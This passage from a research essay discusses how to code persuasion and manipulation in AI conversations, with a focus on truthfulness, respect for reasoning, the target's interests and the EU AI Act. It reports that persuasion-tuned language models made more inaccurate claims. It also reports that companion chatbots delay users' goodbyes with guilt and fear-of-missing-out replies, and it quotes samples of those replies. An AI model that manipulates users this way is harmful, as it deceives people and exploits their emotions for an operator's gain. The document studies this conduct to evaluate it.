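| Appeal to guilt | Tells the target that something they did or might not do is wrong | Truthfulness, if the blame is unfounded; rational agency, if the pressure crowds out reasons | No |
| Appeal to fear | Warns of a danger | Truthfulness, if the danger is exaggerated or invented | Yes |
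| Othering and maligning | Contrasts the target's group with another group and attributes faults or blame to it | Truthfulness, if the charge is unfounded | Partly: blame must be unfair, but the faults need not be false |
| Doubt in one's environment | Questions the reliability of people or institutions around the target | Truthfulness, if there are no grounds; rational agency, if it leaves the target nobody to check with | No |
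| Doubt in one's perception | Questions the target's memory, perspective or abilities | Truthfulness and rational agency | Partly: it includes gaslighting, but also ordinary questioning |
| False promises | Offers a reward or good outcome | Truthfulness, if the outcome is very unlikely | Yes |
| Social conformity pressure | Tells the target what other people do or expect | Truthfulness, if the norm is misreported; rational agency, if the message threatens rejection | Only in the word "pressure" |
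| False urgency or scarcity | States that time or supply is short | Truthfulness, if it is not | Only in the name |

The label "false scarcity" separates cleanly into a technique and a judgement about its use. The technique is appealing to scarcity, which has many honest uses. Whether a given use was honest depends on whether the thing was actually scarce.

Coders can separate a promise from its legitimacy almost as well, but codebook writers have to choose when to test the promise. El-Sayed and colleagues call a promise deceptive if it is not kept, while Akbulut and colleagues ask how likely the reward was. The two tests disagree about a hotel that promises a sea view in good faith and then loses the room to a burst pipe. The second test seems fairer because it depends on what the speaker was in a position to say at the time.

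Coders can also record doubt in one's environment separately from whether that doubt is legitimate. An assistant that tells a user to distrust an email claiming to come from their bank is casting doubt on a source, but the user needs that warning if the email is a scam. Neutral wording keeps useful messages like this from being coded as illegitimate because of their technique.

Maligning is a harder case. The neutral version, attributing faults to another group, also covers a history teacher who explains who profited from the slave trade. An annotator can mark invented accusations as untruthful, and perhaps also a list of true crimes chosen to imply that a whole group is criminal. But El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a model can create a sense of "us" and "them" just by highlighting differences in language, customs or beliefs, and those differences may be real. Such a message most wrongs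 the members of the other group, who aren't its target, and all three legitimacy criteria concern what the message does to the target. An annotator who finds the message vile may therefore have nowhere to record why. A scheme that keeps this cue probably needs another criterion for harm to third parties.

Casting doubt on someone's perception is hard to code neutrally for another reason. "You booked for the 14th, not the 15th" questions the user's memory, and if the booking record shows the 14th, it is a helpful correction. A gaslighter can say the same sentence, but keeps it up, usually over many messages, until the person no longer trusts themselves to check. That damage to rational agency is part of what "gaslighting" means. Philosophers call words that describe and condemn at once "thick concepts". If the codebook writer removes the damage from the definition, it describes only ordinary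 disagreement.

A workable compromise is to code "questions the target's memory" message by message, and to judge rational agency over the whole conversation.

### Neighbouring labels and mixed messages

Neutral labels still need rules for telling them apart, and Piskorski and colleagues supply several. For example, "casting doubt" concerns a person's competence or credibility, while "questioning the reputation" concerns their moral character. Mentioning a value such as liberty counts as an "appeal to values" when it is part of an argument, but as "loaded language" when it is only a flattering or damning adjective.

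Examples that fall just on either side of a line are especially useful. Wei and colleagues give their AI judge such a pair for misrepresentation. In both examples, a witness saw a man built like the defendant near a shop. The prosecutor misrepresents this evidence by claiming that the witness identified the defendant inside the shop, but not by reporting the sighting correctly and arguing that it points to the defendant, even if that inference is weak.

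An entry for the hotel message, written along these lines, might look like this:

- Label: scarcity.
- Definition: the message states or implies that the supply of something is limited.
- Apply it to: "Only two rooms left", whether or not that is true.
- Do not apply it to: "This price ends at midnight", which limits time and gets the label "urgency".
- If both appear, use both labels.

The last rule matters because real messages mix techniques. Petrova and colleagues allowed only one label per turn and acknowledge that this may undercount strategies that occur together. One of their examples of reciprocity reads, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The offer to match is reciprocity, but the turn also praises the target and makes a small gift sound worthwhile, and neither of those moves is coded under their rule.

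Allowing only one technique label per message is more of a problem in a two-axis scheme, because each legitimacy code applies to a technique label. Suppose a message says "Only two rooms left, and most guests add breakfast", and the first claim is true but the second is false. With one label, the annotator has to choose which claim to judge. With two, the annotator can code the scarcity claim as truthful and the social proof claim as untruthful.

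Piskorski and colleagues mark the exact stretch of text for each technique, so one sentence can carry several labels. Wei and colleagues ask their judge about each strategy separately, which also allows any number of labels but means running the judge many times on the same text. Marking the exact words seems better suited to two-axis coding because it shows which claim the legitimacy code refers to.

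### How fine the labels should be

A codebook with more labels captures more detail but gives annotators more chances to confuse similar labels. When Petrova and colleagues had an expert check a sample of labels, most disagreements were over similar pairs such as "Emotional Appeal" and "Empathy Appeal". Five of the 41 strategies never appeared, and only 22 appeared in at least 20 conversations, the minimum the researchers set for testing a strategy. The main model labeled 683 turns "Credibility Appeal" but only seven "Expertise" and seven "Authority", which suggests that those three could have been one label.

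Yet the study's clearest result would have disappeared under coarser labels. Once the researchers corrected for running many tests, guilt induction was significantly associated with whether people donated, but none of the 11 broader categories was. Only 32.7% of the conversations that contained guilt induction ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the others. Guilt made up about a tenth of the turns in its category, so the moral appeals grouped with it hid the pattern. Wei and colleagues put guilt, fear and anger under one label, which could hide similar differences. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that guilt makes agreement more likely, while anger sometimes provokes counter-arguments.

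Two levels of label are useful because annotators can choose a fine label, and analysts can fall back on the broader category when the fine labels are too rare or too unreliable. For two-axis coding, it is reasonable to split a label when its two halves need different facts to judge their legitimacy. Urgency and scarcity should be separate because urgency depends on a deadline and scarcity depends on stock. "Emotional Appeal" and "Empathy Appeal" could probably be merged, since an annotator would ask much the same questions about both.

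The choice also limits comparisons between studies. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares its own 48 strategies with the 23-technique list that Piskorski and colleagues later extended. Twenty of the 23 have a counterpart, but only 13 match directly. For example, "loaded language" concerns the choice of words, while its nearest counterpart, "emotional appeal", also covers frightening or moving scenarios described in plain words. A model may therefore seem to use more emotional appeals in one study than in another only because the first study used a broader definition.

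The same name can refer to different techniques. Cialdini uses "reciprocity" to mean that people repay what they receive. Wei and colleagues call that "favor" and use "reciprocity" for echoing someone's arguments or style of speech.

### One technique, several mechanisms

Classifying guilt induction by how it operates kept moral judgement out of the label but added a claim about psychology. Petrova and colleagues classify it under moral obligation, which would presumably lead people to give, but they explain why people gave less by citing reactance, which would make people resist. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which people complied more because they expected to feel guilty if they refused. "Don't you want to help stop that?" could work in any of these ways without a change in wording.

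The low donation rate doesn't show that guilt appeals made targets less likely to donate. Petrova and colleagues note that persuaders may have turned to guilt after sensing that the target was going to refuse. Consistent with this, 45.9% of targets donated when the first guilt appeal came early in the conversation, but only 15.6% did when it came late. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt appeals. Some late appeals may have had no effect because the target had already decided.

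It therefore seems safer to define a technique by what the message visibly does and to list its possible mechanisms in the codebook, so the annotator doesn't have to choose among them for each message.

Some labels need rewriting before this is possible. Wei and colleagues define anchoring as relying on the first piece of information as a reference point, which describes what happens in the listener's mind. An annotator could instead look for a message that mentions one figure before asking the target to judge another, such as a €400 suite listed just above a €180 room. Their definition of priming, the use of small cues to activate thoughts, often unconsciously, is harder to rewrite this way, because almost any word could prime something and the text doesn't show which words did.

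## Judging truthfulness and respect for the target's reasoning

After annotators have coded a technique in neutral terms, they must still judge whether this use of it was legitimate. "Was it truthful?" and "Did it respect the target's rational agency?" are too broad to answer consistently, so codebook writers need to break each into smaller questions. For truthfulness, this mostly means separating faults that people often lump together. Rational agency is harder because philosophers disagree about what it takes to respect someone's reasoning, and the same message can pass one philosopher's test and fail another's.

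### Four questions about truthfulness

Suppose a guest asks a hotel assistant for a quiet room on Friday night. The assistant could fail on truthfulness in at least four ways, each with its own question:

1. Is any statement false? The assistant writes "Only two rooms left" when forty are empty.
2. Do true statements lead the reader to a false conclusion? It writes "Only two rooms left at this price" when dozens more cost one euro extra.
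3. Does the message leave out something that matters to the target's decision? It writes "This room faces the garden", where builders start work at seven each morning.
4. Did the speaker have grounds for the claim? It writes "Only two rooms left" without access to the hotel's bookings.

A claim without grounds can still be true. If the assistant guesses that the hotel has two rooms left and happens to be right, the guest has still relied on a guess that looked like knowledge. An annotator who checks only the number of rooms would judge the message truthful. Language models can produce specific figures without evidence, so checking whether a claim has grounds probably matters more for them than for a hotel receptionist.

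The four questions need different evidence. An annotator can sometimes catch a false statement from the transcript alone, if the assistant contradicts itself or gets a sum wrong, but usually needs outside facts. For a misleading statement, the annotator uses the transcript to work out what an ordinary guest would take "at this price" to imply, then uses outside facts to check whether the implication is true.

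To judge an omission, a coder needs to know what else was true and what the target cared about. The builders matter because the guest asked for quiet. Every message leaves out almost everything, so the codebook needs a limit. A reasonable rule is to count an omission only if the speaker knew or should have known the fact, and the fact bears on something the target has asked for or obviously wants. An omission may count even when the target ends up with a true belief. A health assistant that hides the one unfavorable study about a good treatment has left out something relevant, even if the treatment is the right choice.

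The question about grounds depends on what the speaker had access to. Evaluators of AI systems can often answer it from records outside the conversation, such as a log of whether the assistant looked up the bookings. If the log shows no lookup, an annotator can fail the claim without knowing how many rooms there were. Without the log, the annotator often has to answer "cannot tell", and the codebook should allow that answer for all four questions.

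### Truthfulness and technique in fact-checked claims

Lists of misinformation strategies often mix these questions with techniques. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* derives its 48 strategies from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five tactics for each claim, and two researchers merged the resulting 28,000 codes. "Cherry-picking" and "lack of context" are both omissions. "Unverified claims", which come without evidence that anyone could confirm, are close to claims without grounds, but a speaker may have good evidence and not mention it. "Fabrication" requires an intention to deceive, which an annotator can seldom judge from a single claim.

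The frequencies suggest that falsehood is hard to see in a claim's wording. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims false, but GPT-4o applied the code "fabrication" to only 1.2%. Using broader groups, the researchers found manipulated information in 33.6% of claims and fabricated information, which includes unverified claims, in 12.4%. They take this as a sign that misinformation distorts facts more often than it invents them. They may be right, but an invented quotation can look just like a real one, so a model that reads the claim may miss some inventions.

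By the researchers' own judgement, only three of the 23 techniques that other teams use to label news articles lack any counterpart among these strategies (appeal to hypocrisy, red herring and "conversation killer"). The comparison is more revealing in the other direction. Many of the misinformation strategies have no counterpart in the news list, and most of these concern the state of the information:

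- fabrication, unverified claims and false attribution
- cherry-picking, lack of context and partial truth
- misrepresentation, misleading statistics and misleading headlines
- historical revisionism

The researchers attribute the difference to the lists' purposes. The news list describes rhetoric, which need not be false, while fact-checked misinformation often damages or fakes evidence as well. The items they share are therefore mostly techniques, and the misinformation list adds truthfulness failures. The split isn't perfect, because the misinformation list also adds vivid imagery and scientific jargon, which can accompany accurate claims.

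The 48 strategies include "appeal to authority", found in 50.2% of claims, and "false attribution" (citing a reputable source to support something false or misleading), found in 23.7%. A two-axis scheme would code both as appeals to authority and record the difference between them in the truthfulness code.

These figures can't show which techniques are signs of falsehood. Only 4.3% of the claims were rated true, so there is little to compare the false ones with. Emotional appeals appear in 64.7% of the claims, but they might be just as common in accurate news.

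An evaluator who forgets this may start to distrust true claims. In one of the study's experiments, language models played American survey respondents and rated, from 1 to 7, how believable 240 false and 40 true claims were. Some first read about common strategies in misinformation, while others also read a reminder that a strategy shows how a claim is communicated, "not whether it is true".

The reminder made a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims for which it reported no factual basis, it rated true claims 0.88 points above false ones with no briefing. Describing the strategies cut this gap to 0.44, because it rated the true claims lower, and adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder. Its gap over all the claims grew from 0.77 to 1.61 with the strategies alone, and to 2.06 with the reminder.

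Average belief in true claims was almost identical among 749 American adults whichever briefing they read, so they did not become more cynical either. However, the full briefing did not significantly improve their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones. For an LLM judge, it seems wise to include the reminder in the prompt or to assign the technique and truthfulness codes in separate runs. Otherwise, the judge may be more likely to call a message false because it has just labeled it "appeal to fear".

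### When the technique is giving facts

A respectable technique can mislead an annotator in the opposite way. Giving people facts and evidence is the standard example of legitimate influence, so an annotator might expect attempts that use it to be highly accurate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and randomly assigned one of eight prompts. One prompt was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others suggested storytelling, moral arguments or appeals to what other people think, and one called for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence.

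The prompt about facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Prompts that led to more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with each additional claim corresponding to about 0.30 more points.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of it with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the most persuasive models concentrated on facts:

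| Model | Accurate claims with the facts prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The prompt asked these models for high-quality facts and did not tell them to be less accurate. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this prompt, and fewer than ten under the others. Coding the technique as "presents information" would not have shown that over a third of that information was wrong.

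Accuracy and persuasiveness did not always trade off against each other. At every turn, the researchers used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would shift someone's opinion and to choose among them. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. But training the same models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

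The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests the errors were mostly a by-product of making so many claims. The evidence from the fabrication test is fairly weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In any case, a truthfulness code should not depend on whether a falsehood worked, since a guest who ignores the line about two rooms has still received a false statement.

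Rating claims one at a time can identify only false statements. A model could make 25 accurate claims in favour of a policy, leave out every serious objection, and score 100%. Such omissions were probably common, since the researchers had told the models to argue for one side.

A yes-or-no code for truthfulness also works poorly for conversations with this many claims. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all 25 claims in a conversation are true is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so a rule that fails any conversation with a false statement would fail nearly three-quarters of them. It would also treat a wrong date the same as an invented death toll. It is better to code each claim separately and record whether each error could have affected the target's decision.

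### Four tests of respect for rational agency

A message can be accurate and still treat the target badly, for example by wearing them down. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what goes wrong in such cases, usually while defining manipulation. Annotators could draw a question from each of four such accounts.

#### Bypassing deliberation

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's deliberation. An annotator applying this view would ask whether the message could change what the target does without the target deliberating.

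The answer depends on how literally the annotator takes "without". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a strict reading covers influences like hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as people imagine them, but misses guilt trips and emotional blackmail. On that reading, nearly every chat message would pass, because the target reads it and can think about it. A loose reading that covers every non-rational influence catches far too much, including dressing up for a job interview. One could count fitting emotions as part of reasoning, but then the annotator has to decide which emotions are fitting, a judgment the test was supposed to help with.

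The strict reading is still useful for features that the target may never think about, such as the order of options. Developers sometimes defend an ordering on the grounds that something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. His push isn't excused by the fact that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Likewise, having to list some room first doesn't excuse a hotel assistant for starting with the worst value to take advantage of tired guests' tendency to choose the top one.

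#### Inducing a faulty mental state

The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. So the annotator asks whether the message pushes the target towards a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a distorted sense of what matters.

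This gives annotators something definite to look for, and it allows for honest appeals to emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it as the most influential account but argues that it fails. One problem is that nagging and peer pressure need not involve any trick. The target may see the situation clearly and give in anyway.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. In a case from Anne Barnhill, a father named Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Mike sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty. He therefore passes a test based on what the influencer considers faulty, as Noggle proposed, but probably fails one based on whether so much guilt is really warranted. A codebook has to specify one standard, and the second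 suits AI systems better because annotators don't need to know what a model believes, although they do need to judge how much guilt is warranted.

#### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Influence is covert in this sense if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The annotator therefore asks whether the target could easily find out how the message was influencing them.

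The idea fits the worry that online systems hold a great deal of information about their users and use it covertly. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. But Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be open too. Janice can see exactly what her father is doing. In another of his examples, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness, and is open about why. She relapses and loses the promotion.

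Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence isn't. This condition covers the false friend who gives biased advice, but not the openly hostile colleague or the teenager who nags for a new phone, one of the counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

#### Carelessness about the target's reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. He later renamed this "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. They just don't care about helping the target see the reasons for and against a choice. For example, someone may share fake news mainly to show which group they belong to, without much concern for whether it informs anyone. The annotator asks whether the speaker chose this way of influencing the target because it would reveal reasons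 or only because it would have the desired effect.

The transcript rarely shows whether an influence attempt passes Klenk's test, but evidence from the development process might. The reward model in the political experiments selected replies by how far they would shift opinions. Helping the person understand the issue counted only if it made the reply more persuasive. That selection process seems to fail Klenk's test, even though many of the replies it chose were accurate and reasonable. Annotators could look for similar evidence in an operator's instructions or a model's private reasoning. They would then not have to decide whether a language model has intentions of its own.

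### A sincere warning about smoking

Suppose someone who has smoked for twenty years asks a health assistant whether it is still worth quitting. The assistant describes the risks accurately and adds, "Picture yourself at sixty, stopping for breath halfway up your own stairs." The developers told it to use vivid descriptions because they believe many smokers know the statistics without taking them in. The technique is an appeal to fear, and given the usual facts about smoking, it meets the standard of truthfulness.

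| Test | Does the warning fail? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation | Not on a strict reading, because the user has to read and imagine the scene; yes on a loose one, because the scene adds feeling without adding much information | Which reading the codebook adopts |
| Faulty mental state | No, because the danger is serious and bears directly on the question | Exaggerating the danger, or using the same scene to frighten someone who smoked one cigarette at a party |
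| Hidden influence | No, because the user can easily tell that the assistant is trying to alarm them into quitting | Secretly timing the warning for moments when the user's data suggests they are anxious |
| Carelessness | No, because the developers chose the scene to help the user grasp the risk | Choosing it because it sold the most subscriptions to a quitting app |

The loose reading of "bypassing" seems to be the one that doesn't fit. Under it, a doctor would also be wrong to show a patient a frightening video out of real concern, which Blumenthal-Barby found acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats graphic warnings about smoking as a problem for this reading, since they don't seem manipulative even when they contain no new information.

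Small changes to the case make the other tests give conflicting results. If the assistant sends the same scene every hour for a week, the user's fear still suits the danger and nothing is hidden, but the messages would probably fail Klenk's test, because by the tenth one the scene no longer shows the user a new reason. If the operator chose the scene to increase sales, the words and the user's fear might be the same as in the sincere case, so an annotator with only the transcript would have no grounds to fail it.

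It therefore makes sense to ask about faulty mental states when coding a message, and about carelessness when coding the instructions or training behind it. The annotator should record which test the message failed. The codebook should leave false beliefs to the truthfulness code. Otherwise a simple lie would automatically fail on rational agency too, and the two codes would agree more often than they should.

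### Why hidden does not simply mean manipulative

Muir and colleagues' study of public attitudes gives some reason not to rely on hiddenness alone. They compiled a taxonomy of 42 influence techniques from 34 earlier articles, then dropped two that people in a pilot study found confusing. Participants placed the other 40 on the scale from persuasion to coercion. They also rated how harmful and how effective each technique would be, how much choice it would leave them, and how hard it would be to detect the speaker's intentions.

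People rated persuasive techniques as more covert than manipulative and coercive ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On seven-point scales, the persuasive cluster averaged 2.22 for harm and 4.12 for covertness, while the manipulative-coercive cluster averaged 4.89 for harm and 2.53 for covertness. The two clusters did not differ significantly in effectiveness or choice. People rated being friendly and helpful as the most covert technique, at 5.06, and one of the least harmful. They rated threats as the most harmful and least covert.

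This is weaker evidence against the hidden-influence account than it first appears. Susser and colleagues would call a threat coercion, which they already consider open, and the cluster combines coercion with manipulation. The techniques that participants placed near the middle of the scale, at manipulation, are a fairer test, and they are mixed:

| Technique | Position on the scale (4 = manipulation) | Covertness |
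|---|---|---|
| Treating someone as if they already behave as desired | 3.94 | 4.10 |
| Reminding someone of their commitments | 4.06 | 2.99 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 2.34 |
| Eliciting guilt | 4.49 | 3.13 |

Persistence and guilt fit better with another account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The manipulator makes it unpleasant to refuse, perhaps by sulking or asking repeatedly. A codebook could cover this by also having coders judge whether the message makes refusal unpleasant or exhausting for reasons unrelated to the merits of the choice.

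The ratings also depend on who gives them. The 21 participants most prone to reactance rated the techniques as more covert and more harmful than the 16 least prone did. Annotators with different temperaments might disagree in the same way.

Above all, the participants rated techniques in general and had no conversation to read. A high covertness rating for friendliness means people think friendliness can hide a motive. Whether a particular friendly hotel assistant is hiding one depends on its operator's instructions.

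## Judging whether the influence serves the target's interests

A message can be accurate and leave the target free to think, but still steer them towards something that does them no good. For example, a hotel assistant might give five true reasons to book the suite to a guest who arrives at midnight and leaves at six. The third legitimacy criterion covers such cases. To apply it, an annotator needs an account of what is good for the target, and there are at least three to choose from.

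### Three standards of interest

Each standard gives the annotator a different question:

- **What the target wants now:** does the message steer the user towards something they have said or clearly shown they want?
- **What the target would want if informed:** would this user choose it if they understood the relevant facts?
- **Welfare by an outside measure:** is it likely to leave the user better off in health, money or some other respect, whatever they think of it?

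Suppose a man asks a health assistant how to cover a mole on his back before a beach holiday. He mentions that it has grown and darkened since spring, and that he doesn't want to see a doctor. The assistant answers his question, then urges him to book an appointment, and urges him again each time he changes the subject.

His reasons for refusing matter. He might be 45 and believe that only painful moles are dangerous. Or he might be 88, know that the mole could be cancer, and have decided after two hard rounds of treatment for something else that he doesn't want to see any more doctors.

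| Standard | The man of 45 | The man of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| What he wants now | Fails | Fails |
| What he would want if informed | Passes | Fails |
| Expected health | Passes | Probably passes |

The first standard needs the least evidence, because the 45-year-old man has said what he wants. But people want several things at once. He wants to avoid doctors, and presumably he also wants to see his children grow up. If the annotator counts that deeper wish, the first standard starts to turn into the second.

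The second standard needs a limit on what the imagined, informed person knows. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* contain a usable list, although the Commission wrote it for a different purpose. According to the Guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect the person's behaviour.

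Under the third standard, annotators can look up much of the answer, but somebody has to pick the measure. John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere. This seems right about the 88-year-old man, who knows what another round of treatment would put him through, but less convincing about the 45-year-old, who is wrong about moles.

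The informed standard therefore looks like the best default. Outside measures are evidence of what most informed people would choose, and the annotator should presume that the user would choose the same unless the transcript shows that this user has different priorities.

Annotators should also judge the result that was likely at the time of the message, so that the advice doesn't become illegitimate because the mole turns out to be harmless. They should consider only that result here. The man might be glad he went to the doctor and still resent the nagging, but annotators should code the nagging under rational agency.

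### Manipulating someone for their own good

Philosophers disagree about whether the target's interests belong in the definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill thinks they do. She accepts the account of faulty mental states in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), but adds that the influence is typically against the target's self-interest.

The extra condition has some appeal. If a friend exaggerates a nervous runner's chances before a race, the runner forms a false belief, but many people would hesitate to call the friend manipulative.

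"Typically" is hard to apply, though. Suppose the assistant frightens the man of 45 into seeing a doctor by inventing a statistic about how fast such moles kill, and the doctor finds an early cancer. Invented statistics usually work against people's interests, but this one may have saved his life. An annotator would call the message manipulative if they judged this type of influence in general, but might not if they judged only this instance.

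The main objection is that people often manipulate those they care about. Noggle observes that much manipulation happens between friends and loved ones, and that people who would never assault or steal from anyone still manipulate. Some of them surely mean well. In Barnhill's own example, Mike, a father worried about his daughter's safety, guilts her out of a trip to New York. If benefit to the target ruled out manipulation, a parent or a wellness company could defend almost any tactic by pointing to its good results.

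The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces manipulation with a case that suggests most people can recognise it without knowing whose interests it serves. Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, or make her feel guilty for preferring Y. The case doesn't say whether X would be better for Tonya.

One reply to Barnhill is that the target's interests may affect how bad an act is without affecting whether it is manipulative. Stealing a smoker's cigarettes is still theft even if it improves their health, though it is a lesser wrong than stealing their insulin. Similarly, the invented statistic would be manipulative whether or not it served the man's interests, but it would be worse if it sent him to a clinic that sells useless treatments. Akbulut and colleagues make much the same distinction between process harm and outcome harm.

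For a codebook, this reply seems better than building interests into the definition. Annotators can mark the invented statistic as failing on truthfulness but passing on interests, which fairly describes paternalistic manipulation. A separate code for interests also records the opposite case, where honest reasons lead someone to a bad choice. The guest with the suite can complain that the assistant served the hotel at her expense, but it would be odd for her to say it manipulated her.

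The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism discusses whether the word "paternalistic" describes a policy or condemns it, and notes that using the word as a criticism doesn't make it an evaluative term. A codebook that uses the label should define it as purely descriptive.

### Harm as a condition in EU law

The EU AI Act makes harm to interests a condition of its ban on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system meets all four of these conditions:

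1. Someone puts the system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

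The second, third and fourth conditions roughly match a technique code, a rational agency code and an interests code, except that the wording of the second already implies that the techniques it lists are wrong. The fourth also covers harm to other people, which the three legitimacy criteria do not.

Akbulut and colleagues describe this definition as based mainly on outcomes. That makes it hard to test in advance, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. Akbulut's team instead measured changes in belief and behaviour, and found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict those changes.

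In its guidelines, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which falls outside the ban. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about the system's objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to evaluate that information and choose freely. The Commission adds that manipulation "often" benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. The word "often", like Barnhill's "typically", allows for manipulation that benefits the target.

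Two of the Commission's examples show that consent can affect whether a system is manipulative, while harm affects whether it is banned. In the first, an app uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The Commission says this is not manipulative if the app is open about it and users freely agree. In the second, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from habits such as smoking. The Commission doesn't mention consent in this example. It lists the chatbot among systems that may be manipulative but fall outside the ban because they are unlikely to cause significant harm, reasoning that the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting.

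That reasoning uses an outside measure of welfare. The Commission doesn't ask whether these smokers want to quit, so the same answer would seem to apply to someone who knows the risks and has decided to keep smoking. The chatbot might still break other EU laws, but Article 5 would not stop this kind of paternalistic manipulation.

The harm also has to be serious. The Commission would look at its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it builds up over time or can be reversed. Bruises or passing discomfort would usually not be enough. A high threshold makes some sense because breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it also makes "not prohibited under Article 5" a poor substitute for "serves the user's interests" when annotating. A chatbot that talks someone into a slightly worse phone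 contract would probably escape the ban and still fail the criterion.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to Article 5 by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines followed two days later and are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the provision differently. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change the ban on manipulation. It added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

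### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

AI companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support through a chatbot. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their operators gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye, because that is when the operator's interest most clearly conflicts with what the user wants. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, the share in which users said goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%.

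The researchers first audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply, collecting 200 replies per app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, with very high agreement on every app (alpha of at least 0.91).

At least one tactic appeared in 59.0% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57.0% from Talkie, 31.0% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation, and sold no premium add-ons at the time.

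The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, chose one of three farewells, and received either a plain goodbye or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

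| Tactic | Reply in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
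| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
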